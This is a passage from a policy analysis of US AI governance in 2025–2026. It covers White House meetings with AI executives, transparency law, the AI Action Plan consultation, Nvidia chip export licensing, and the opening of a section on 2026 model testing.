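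Trump and Brin had also spoken in private beforehand. Trump remarked that Brin had been "saying a lot in the Oval Office", and Brin replied that there was no need to go into "all the details" of that conversation. He then said that AI was at an "inflection point" and that models were about to become "profoundly useful". The private talk could have been about risk or about the Google court case.

The official release quotes nine executives, all talking about investment, American leadership or their gratitude to the administration. If the White House had wanted credit for dealing with AI risk, it could easily have added a sentence about it. It did something similar in April 2026, when it said after a meeting with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the two sides had discussed the balance between innovation and safety, as Global News reported. Risk was therefore probably not a main topic of the 2025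 dinner, although the public record would look the same if the two sides had discussed it and neither wanted to publicise it.

Officials do not seem to have described any other White House meeting with AI companies in 2025 as being about risk, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. On 18 December, representatives of 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met Kratsios and Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that they discussed the Genesis Mission, Trump's order for the Energy Department and science agencies to adopt AI.

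Many other contacts get no publicity. At the education meeting, Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer mentioned in passing that her staff had held "dozens of meetings" about AI training with industry, governors' offices and workforce agencies. The public learned little more than that these meetings took place, even though AI training was a routine subject that the administration was eager to talk about.

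### The law on advisory committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it worried about private groups advising officials out of public view. A committee covered by the act must have a charter and a membership that fairly balances points of view. It must also announce its meetings in the Federal Register, keep minutes, and generally let the public attend and read its papers. If the act had applied to the September dinner, the White House would have had to explain why almost every outside guest was a business executive, an investor or one of their partners.

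The act has large exceptions, however. It does not cover a committee made up wholly of federal officers and employees. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a doctors' group argued that President Bill Clinton's task force on health care could not use this exception because its chair, Hillary Clinton, held no government job. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a First Lady counts as an official under the act, so the task force could meet in private.

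The same court also distinguished between a committee and a collection of individuals. To fall under the act, a group needs, in large measure, an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Federal regulations similarly let officials meet with a group and ask each person for an individual opinion, as long as they don't seek the advice of the group as a whole. In practice the difference is small, because ten executives who each tell the president that permits take too long have given him much the same advice as a committee that votes on it.

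The second line of cases came from the energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney led in 2001. Its official members all worked for the government. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for its records, alleging that energy executives and lobbyists had participated so fully that they were effectively members. In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the appeals court and told it to give more weight to the burden such demands for information place on the White House. The appeals court ended the case in 2005, holding that an outsider becomes a member only by having a vote in the committee's decisions or, if the committee works by consensus, a veto over them.

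This test leaves much influence outside the act. A lobbyist could attend every meeting of a task force and draft its report, and the task force would still count as purely official if only officials could approve the text. The court had a serious reason for its rule, since a president who had to open every policy discussion with an outsider to the public would find it hard to get candid advice. But under this rule, an administration can avoid the act by keeping the formal decisions to itself.

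The 2025 events fall well within these exceptions. The education task force had only officials as members, and the companies that spoke to it had no vote. The dinner guests had no fixed membership and produced no joint recommendation. The White House had a more formal channel in the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks chaired and to which the act applies, but nothing required Trump to use it.

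### Presidential records, visitor logs and lobbying reports

Notes or emails about the Oval Office conversation may well exist. The Presidential Records Act requires the White House to preserve its records, but the public can't request them until five years after a president leaves office, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025) explained. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the public could first request them under that rule in January 2034. A president can withhold some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. AI models become outdated within months, so records released that late would come too late to affect policy.

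Visitor logs could give the public some information sooner. The Secret Service records who enters the White House complex, and the Obama administration published nearly six million of these records, according to the National Security Archive (2017), a research group that campaigns for open government. Trump stopped publication in 2017. Biden restarted it, and in February 2025 the White House confirmed that it would again keep the logs private.

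No law required Obama or Biden to publish the visitor logs. Judicial Watch pointed out in 2017 that the Obama administration had also treated the logs as exempt from freedom of information requests. The appeals court in Washington had sided with the administration in 2013, at least for visits to the president and his closest staff. Each president can therefore change the publication policy on the first day in office.

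The Trump White House rejects the charge of secrecy. Its spokeswoman Taylor Rogers told reporters that the president was giving people and the press "a level of access and transparency never seen before", according to Fox News. The 2025 events partly support this. Trump let cameras into the dinner and took questions on subjects his guests would have preferred to avoid, and the White House released a transcript the next day. The Biden White House issued only a short readout of its May 2023 meeting, but that readout did name the risks discussed. The president also decides which events the press sees, while a visitor log includes visits he would rather not publicize.

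Published visitor logs would still have added little to what is known about the 4 September dinner, because the guests' names are already public. A log entry lists the visitor, the time and usually the host, but not what they said. Logs would be more useful for private meetings, such as those of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who missed the dinner and tends to prefer one-to-one conversations, as Smith notes.

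Companies that lobby the federal government must also file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The reports list total spending, the subjects and bills involved, and which chambers of Congress, agencies or White House offices the lobbyists contacted. They don't identify the official, the date or the position the company took. A company that spends $1 million in a quarter lobbying on AI, taxes and immigration can report it as one sum, so outsiders can't tell from the report how much of it concerned safety rules.

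These reports mostly leave out chief executives. The act counts employees as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying over three months. An executive who attends a dinner with the president falls far short of that threshold. The reports therefore give a reasonable picture of how much a company's Washington office lobbies, but little information about the conversations that probably matter most.

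### Who was missing, and the case for talking to builders

Three of the four chief executives from the May 2023 meeting came to the 2025 dinner. The fourth, Amodei, is not on Smith's list, and neither is anyone else from Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether the White House invited the company. Elon Musk, who owned xAI and had fallen out with Trump earlier in the year, said he had been invited but couldn't attend. A White House spokesperson confirmed that his company would send a representative, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner*.

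The list also contains no independent AI safety researcher and none of the consumer, labour or civil rights groups that Harris had consulted in 2023. Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and chairs a large charitable foundation, came closest to representing anyone outside business. The education meeting was broader. Kratsios welcomed parents' groups and nonprofits, and Code.org had a speaking slot, although its lead partners are Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

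On the morning of the dinner, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and an ally of Trump, told a conservative conference in Washington that the government "should inspect all of these frontier AI systems". At the dinner, none of the executives mentioned the idea while the press was in the room.

The administration dealt directly with the people who build AI because it saw its main task as staying ahead of China and thought that electricity and permits were holding the companies back. Wright told the education meeting that the country would "not win at AI" without far more power generation. The executives knew where they wanted to build and how much power they needed, and the president could tell his agencies to help. "All I can do is implement and make it a lot easier for you," Trump said at the dinner. Brin welcomed an administration that was "supporting our companies" and not "fighting with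 them".

This argument is fairly strong for infrastructure. A company that has waited two years for a grid connection is a good source on the problems with getting one, and officials can check its complaint against the utility's records. Neighbours who will live beside the data centre and share the power supply have a different view, but they can at least see what the company is building.

The argument is weaker for the risks of the models themselves. A government that refused to talk to developers would be badly informed. But developers stand to lose money from delaying a release, and without independent testers or critics present, officials would struggle to notice what the developers leave out. Inviting more people would help only a little, because officials would need test results they could check themselves.

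## The AI Action Plan of 2025: a consultation in writing

Six months before the September dinner, several of the companies that attended had sent written replies to a public request for comments on national AI policy. They told the White House what they wanted from it, and some raised the dangers of advanced models. The government published the replies, so anyone can compare the companies' requests with the plan that followed.

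### From order to plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order set out a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025) and gave a group of presidential advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on 6 February, in the Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). The plan was meant to keep America dominant in AI and to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. Commenters who wanted stricter rules were therefore arguing against part of the plan's stated purpose.

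The comment period closed on 15 March after just over five weeks, though the White House (2025) called it a seven-week period. Six days later, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments, presumably while officials were still processing them. The final collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, contains 10,068, after the federal office that handled the request removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

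The White House published the plan on 23 July. The law firm Katten counts more than 90 policy actions in it, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump issued three executive orders to carry out parts of the plan, covering "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. None of the orders covered testing models or preventing their misuse, so the plan's proposals on those subjects remained recommendations.

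### What the companies asked for

OpenAI (2025) complained of 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and proposed liability protections for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government on security. These would include pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that pre-emption would take an act of Congress, so the White House could not have delivered it alone.

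Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also called for pre-emption of state laws on frontier models, but asked nothing of companies in return. Meta warned that differing state rules would raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*. Anthropic (2025) did not ask for limits on state AI laws.

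OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted the government to be able to assess frontier models for national security risks. OpenAI wanted companies to take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Google also preferred voluntary evaluations, and wanted other countries to accept the results of tests by a developer's home government. Google opposed making developers responsible for misuse by their customers.

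Anthropic was more open to mandatory testing. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, but that the government first had to be able to gather that evidence. As evidence of its own, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting aspects of biological weapons development, to a degree the company found concerning. It also reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most of the questions Anthropic asked it about biological weapons, even when the wording was clearly malicious.

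In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", an export control that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but put many more countries in the top one. Google objected that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted to tighten parts of it. The rule let buyers in the middle tier order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this. Anthropic also wanted controls on the H20, a chip made for sale to China.

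Meta, which publishes models that anyone can download, argued that export controls on such models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

American copyright law allows some uses of protected works without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. OpenAI wanted fair use to cover training AI models. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google also defended fair use. According to Platformer, Meta wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training was fair use. Such an order would have had limited effect, because courts decide what the Copyright Act permits.

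Anthropic's submission does not mention copyright. However, AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose listed members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, filed its own comments stressing the role of existing copyright law.

Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, when it expected training a single frontier model to require about five gigawatts. Google wanted faster permits and more transmission lines. OpenAI asked for both, and also wanted the government to use Title I of the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers prioritise orders of turbines and transformers for data centres.

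Platformer reported that the word "safety" appeared only once each in the OpenAI and Google submissions and never in Meta's. OpenAI used it at least three times, but Platformer was right that the word was rare. Platformer also noted that Anthropic described the risks in terms of national security, so counting the word "safety" misses much of what the companies wrote about danger.

### Requests from outside the industry

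Researchers and campaigners made some of the same requests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked for the federal AI testing body (the AI Safety Institute or its equivalent) to develop methods of checking models for biosecurity weaknesses. It also asked the administration to keep a 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. In such screening, DNA manufacturers check who is placing an order and whether the sequence is dangerous.

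The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025) wanted the institute to regularly assess how advances in AI were changing the risks. The think tank IFP proposed ambitious research programmes on the reliability and security of AI, and more government capacity to evaluate models.

### What the plan took up

The table compares some of these requests with the text of the plan, taken from *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. By July the administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

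| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal capacity to test frontier models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, ARI | CAISI to lead tests in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| A duty to test, if the evidence justifies it | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Lighter environmental review, and federal land for building | Adopted |
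| Continued screening of DNA orders | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, with enforcement | Adopted |
| Pre-emption of state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | No pre-emption, but agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Partly adopted |
| Support for open models, without export controls on them | Meta | Support for open models, but no promise about export controls | Partly adopted |
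| Better enforcement of chip export controls | Anthropic, Google | More monitoring and possible location checks on chips, but no promise of more money | Partly adopted |
| Controls on the H20 chip | Anthropic | Nothing | Absent |
| Protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Absent |

The result on state laws is the most debatable. The companies wanted to be free of certain state rules, but the plan gives states a financial reason not to pass them. It also tells the federal government not to interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but does not define "prudent".

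Researchers at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made a wider comparison. They set aside the comments from individuals and looked at about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics, professional bodies, and state and local governments. They divided the plan's recommendations into those that matched significant trends in the comments and those that seemed to come mainly from the administration's priorities.

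IAPP found that the plan matched the comments on training in AI skills, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. The campaign against "woke AI" did not match them, since few organisations had made it a priority. IAPP also found that on export controls and semiconductor manufacturing, the plan went further than the comments. The plan omitted common requests for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

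IAPP gives no count for any of these themes and does not explain how common a request had to be to qualify as a trend. Its comparison is useful as an informed reading of a large set of documents, but nobody could repeat it to check the result.

The number of people who raised an issue evidently did not determine whether it got into the plan. IAPP reports that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright infringement, but the plan does not address it. In his speech launching the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation.

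### Why a match does not prove influence

After the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. The plan does overlap with that submission, but the submissions also overlap with one another. At least five organisations asked for more federal testing, so even if officials got the idea from the comments, readers can't tell from the plan whose comment persuaded them.

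Officials may also have had some of these ideas before the consultation. A House task force had published 89 recommendations in December 2024, and the House Science Committee (2026) notes that many of them align with the plan, including those on evaluating AI. More than two weeks before his officials asked for comments, Trump had promised at the Stargate announcement to help companies build their own power stations.

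The administration may also have influenced what the companies asked for. OpenAI and Google both quoted Trump's order and a speech by Vice President JD Vance near the start of their submissions. A company that knows what officials want can ask for the same thing, so its request can appear in the final document without having influenced it.

Specific details are better evidence of the companies' influence on the plan than broad themes. Anthropic wanted channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share intelligence about threats, modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers in other industries. The plan proposes an AI version of such a center, but it is for owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and the model was already familiar in Washington. Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target and OpenAI's three tiers would have been easier to trace to the companies, but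 neither is in the plan.

Drafts or internal emails could settle whether comments influenced the plan if they showed officials changing the text after reading them. The plan itself probably never will, since the OpenAI and Google submissions both state that the government may reuse their contents "without attribution".

### The plan's provisions on risk

The AI Action Plan warned that the most capable models might soon create new dangers for national security, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

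| Area | Task | Who was to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test frontier models for the risks above, in partnership with their developers | CAISI, with other expert agencies |
| Evaluation | Examine foreign rivals' systems for back doors and other malicious behaviour | CAISI, with national security agencies |
| Interpretability | Fund research on how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them resist manipulation | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
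| Interpretability | Hold a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and universities |
| Biosecurity | Require federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | No lead agency named |
| Biosecurity | Find a way for DNA suppliers to share data on suspicious customers | Office of Science and Technology Policy |
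| Cybersecurity | Set up the center for sharing information on AI threats | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Cybersecurity | Help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies |

The 2025 plan assigns tasks to agencies and places no new duties on frontier developers. Biden's Order 14110 required developers above a computing threshold to report their test results, but under the plan CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. The plan also includes no instructions on what should happen if a test finds something dangerous.

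The plan also narrows what counts as a risk. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. IAPP found that a significant number of organisations had supported keeping the guide, or even expanding NIST into an independent regulator.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the plan's provisions on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluation and incident response. Its president, Brad Carson, said the plan combined more oversight of AI systems with a "hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". He criticised the threat to state funding.

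### How this differed from rulemaking

In February 2025, the White House asked the public to comment on a plan that nobody had written yet, whereas an agency making a rule by notice and comment has a draft to show. The request appeared in the notices section of the Federal Register. Google could say what it wanted on state laws, but no state could object in its comments to the plan's wording on federal funds, because the public first saw that wording in the finished plan.

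The White House published the comments in April, after the deadline had passed. Some companies had released theirs earlier, but critics generally could not read a company's request in time to file a reply.

Officials also had no duty to respond to the comments they received. Thousands of comments addressed copyright, but the plan omits the subject without explanation.

IAPP describes the plan as an advisory document with neither the force of law nor direct authority even over federal agencies. The three executive orders that came with it do bind agencies, within the limits of the president's powers. A company can ignore the plan unless an agency uses some other power to act on it.

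Courts had little to review in the plan, because they ordinarily hear challenges to agency decisions that change someone's rights or duties, and the plan changed no one's. A state could sue only after losing a grant because of its AI laws. It might then argue that Congress had never allowed the agency to attach that condition to the grant.

A written consultation is still better for the public than a private dinner. This one was open to anyone and left a record of what each company wanted, but it gave outsiders no way to hold officials to the results.

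### What had been done by late 2026

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which led the work on the plan, also oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee. The plan sets no deadlines for its risk provisions and does not require agencies to report publicly on their progress. IAPP noted staffing and budget cuts at NIST, one of those agencies, and in comments published by Brookings, Raj Korpan accused the administration of "gutting" the National Science Foundation while assigning it sweeping tasks.

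The clearest progress has been on DNA screening, although it was slow. Trump had already ordered his science office in May 2025 to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework within 90 days. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the office had done so. The White House released a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, about 15 months after the deadline.

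The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, who must verify both the customer and the sequence. The policy closely follows the plan's recommendation, but NIST still has to develop the standards and tests for screening.

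Those tests will matter because, according to NIST, AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would not detect. The policy makes DNA suppliers and their customers responsible, but not necessarily the developers of the AI that designs the sequences.

On evaluation, the government later tested frontier models with their developers' cooperation and completed a voluntary framework for these tests in August 2026. The plan's other risk provisions are harder for outsiders to track because an agency can start or drop a research programme or hackathon without telling the public how it relates to the plan.

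DNA screening also shows how much the executive branch can do without new legislation. The White House can set rules for most university laboratories by attaching conditions to federal research money. The November policy does not cover private laboratories that take no such money. Earlier in 2026, a group that included scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers asked Congress to make screening mandatory.

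## Chip export rules and private meetings in 2025

Before the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, the administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China, then promised to grant such licences. The public had no formal chance to comment on either decision, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president several times that year. A licence requirement is a binding rule, unlike a pledge made at a White House dinner, and wilfully breaking that rule is a crime.

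### Why the United States controls AI chips

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. American officials fear that China would use these chips for weapons design, cyberattacks and military AI. In August 2022 the government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, and in October 2023 it extended the requirement to other chips above certain performance thresholds (Nvidia, 2026). In 2026 the government also used its export powers against Anthropic's models.

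A threshold gives companies a reason to design chips just below it. Nvidia designed the H20 this way for China, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 does far fewer calculations per second than the H100, but it has fast memory, which helps a buyer run a trained model, and fast links to other chips, which help combine many chips into one large machine.

### From the H20 to the H200

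On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China, and five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the restriction and said it also covered AMD's MI308 chip. The government imposed the requirement on Nvidia by notifying it directly, without first publishing a regulation. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025).

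In mid-July 2025, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences, though the licence requirement stayed in force. Officials began reviewing applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and granted the first licences in August, according to a later company filing.

On 11 August 2025, Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same share. No official document set out the terms. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said later that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). China's government then restricted purchases, and Nvidia could not sell its H20 stock there, so there was little revenue to share.

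**December 2025.** On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the government. The written rule followed in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse applications for chips of this class. They would now decide case by case, on several conditions:

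- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must check each shipment, though it may test a sample.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The rule took effect on the day of publication without notice and comment, as Congress allows for export controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, based on three unnamed sources, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

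The first H200 licences came in February 2026, but China again held back its companies. In July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

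Sales then rose quickly. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which ended in October, but told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them.

### Did the meetings change the policy?

The case that Huang changed the president's mind rests mainly on timing.

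| Contact in 2025 | Who described it | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| Early April: dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Unnamed people, in press reports | Told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 needed a licence |
| July: meeting in Washington | Nvidia | Promised H20 licences within days |
| 6 August: White House meeting | Unnamed people, in press reports; Trump later described the bargaining | Began issuing licences and asked for 15% of revenue |
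| 3 December: meeting about export controls | Huang, speaking to reporters | Announced H200 sales on 8 December |

The April dinner fits this theory poorly. NPR reported on 9 April, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended the dinner. The government imposed the restriction the same day. Either the sources were wrong or officials changed course again, and in both cases Nvidia's access to the president did not prevent the restriction.

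Trade talks with China offer another explanation. China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the administration had tied H20 sales to a deal on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip". In December, less than six weeks after agreeing a trade truce with President Xi Jinping, Trump announced the H200 decision and said he had informed Xi of it.

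Lutnick and Bessent were involved in the policy, so their accounts deserve serious consideration, but they also had a reason to present it as part of a trade deal, since a concession to China looks better as half of a bargain than as a favour to a company. The trade explanation also does not explain the 15% share, from which China gained nothing.

A third possibility is that Trump's advisers already agreed with Huang. Several of them argued, much as he did, that if Nvidia could not sell to China, the Chinese company Huawei would take its customers. A change of policy in his favour therefore does not show that he persuaded anyone.

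The evidence for Huang's influence is strongest on the terms of the sales, because Trump said that Huang got the government's share reduced from 20% to 15%. The meetings were probably one of several causes of the larger decision to allow sales, and the trade talks may have mattered more in July. Licence files might help settle the question, but Congress made them largely confidential.

### The dispute over the government's share

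Critics of the August arrangement raised two legal objections. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

The government could argue that the money was neither a tax nor a fee because Nvidia agreed to pay it, but this argument is weak if the company could not get a licence otherwise. A narrower defence is that the ban on fees covers the handling of an application, and not a condition attached to the licence afterwards. That might satisfy the statute but not the Constitution. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the port. A percentage of revenue likewise depends on the value of the sales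 and not on the exporter's use of a government service.

The day after Trump described the deal, the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Nvidia warned investors that any such request for payment "may subject us to litigation", Fortune reported. But the companies best placed to sue had agreed to pay, and they needed the department's goodwill for their next licence.

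In 2026 the administration collected its share through a 25% import tariff. The January rule requires H200s to be tested in the United States before they go to China, though its explanation does not mention a payment. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so the H200s have to enter the country for testing, and they incur the tariff on entry. The administration had introduced the tariff at about the same time as the rule, for chips with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

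This is a firmer legal basis, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and a 1962 trade law lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because the chips enter the country only for a compulsory test and then leave. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million on the third-quarter sales.

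### The security objection and the administration's reply

The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. Opponents argue that selling it to China relieves the country's main shortage in AI, which is computing power. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by a data centre contractor, estimated that China could legally buy 900,000 H200s under the rule, twice what Chinese factories could make in 2026. This is a rough upper limit, and actual sales were probably far lower.

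The conditions are also hard to enforce after the chips are exported. An American laboratory can confirm what a chip does, but not who will use it in a Chinese data centre a year later. Nvidia says it has no physical control of its products after sale and must rely on its customers' compliance programmes. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, prosecutors unsealed a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*.

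Kessler replied in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kratsios had already promised stricter enforcement of the remaining controls in July 2025 and played down fears of shortages at home, LaRoss (2025) reported in *White House science director looks to ease fears over AI export policy*. Nvidia's newer, more powerful chips remained off limits to China.

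The administration's best argument is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch to Huawei's. But China's government could see this too, and it steered companies towards domestic chips. Its restrictions kept the expected benefit small and, for most of the period, also limited the harm that opponents feared.

Members of both parties in Congress opposed looser controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces board probe amid scrutiny of China chip sales lobbying* (2026). In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but the act did not become law. The January rule includes a milder requirement that exporters certify that American customers will not have to wait. A later administration could drop that requirement without congressional approval.

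Proposals that never became law also affected the chip trade. After members of Congress proposed mandatory security features for chips, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia said these questions discouraged customers.

### Selling to other countries

Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would rescind and replace Biden's diffusion rule on chip exports. In August 2026, Nvidia still described the replacement as uncertain.

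To promote sales, the Commerce Department also launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, according to Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership* (2025). The program aims to sell allied countries complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications. In February 2026 Kratsios announced that the department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

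The department invited public comments on the programme until 28 November 2025, as Mintz noted. It did not consult the public about the licensing policy for China, which, unlike the programme, was binding on companies.

### Contacts during an investigation

In November 2026 attention turned to whether Nvidia had also influenced enforcement of the rules. Since 2024, Commerce Department investigators had been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Kessler had given permission. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request. This summary comes from Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026),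 which also records the Commerce Department's reply that it acted "strictly by the book". No charges are public.

Contact between a manufacturer and investigators can be innocent. Nvidia says it helps the authorities with cases of attempted diversion, and they could hardly trace its chips without that help. Contact that slowed the investigation would be more serious. Democrats in Congress are looking into whether that happened, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Trump said of Huang, "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong" (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026).

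Nvidia's board opened its own investigation on 8 November into Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and possible breaches of export rules. Huang resigned within days. On 17 November the board's chair ruled out his return and announced a committee on export controls, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But Huang was back as chief executive later that month, CBS News reported in *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. In early December the company said it was checking whether certain shipments in Taiwan had complied with American rules, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

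## Model testing in 2026: talks, a voluntary scheme and a compulsory order

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and strictly limited who could use it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that the warning sped up the Trump administration's work on AI security. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who maintain the software, but it also helps attackers, who may need only one unfixed flaw. This gave officials who had spent 2025 promoting AI a reason to examine models before their release.

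### From talks to a postponed signing

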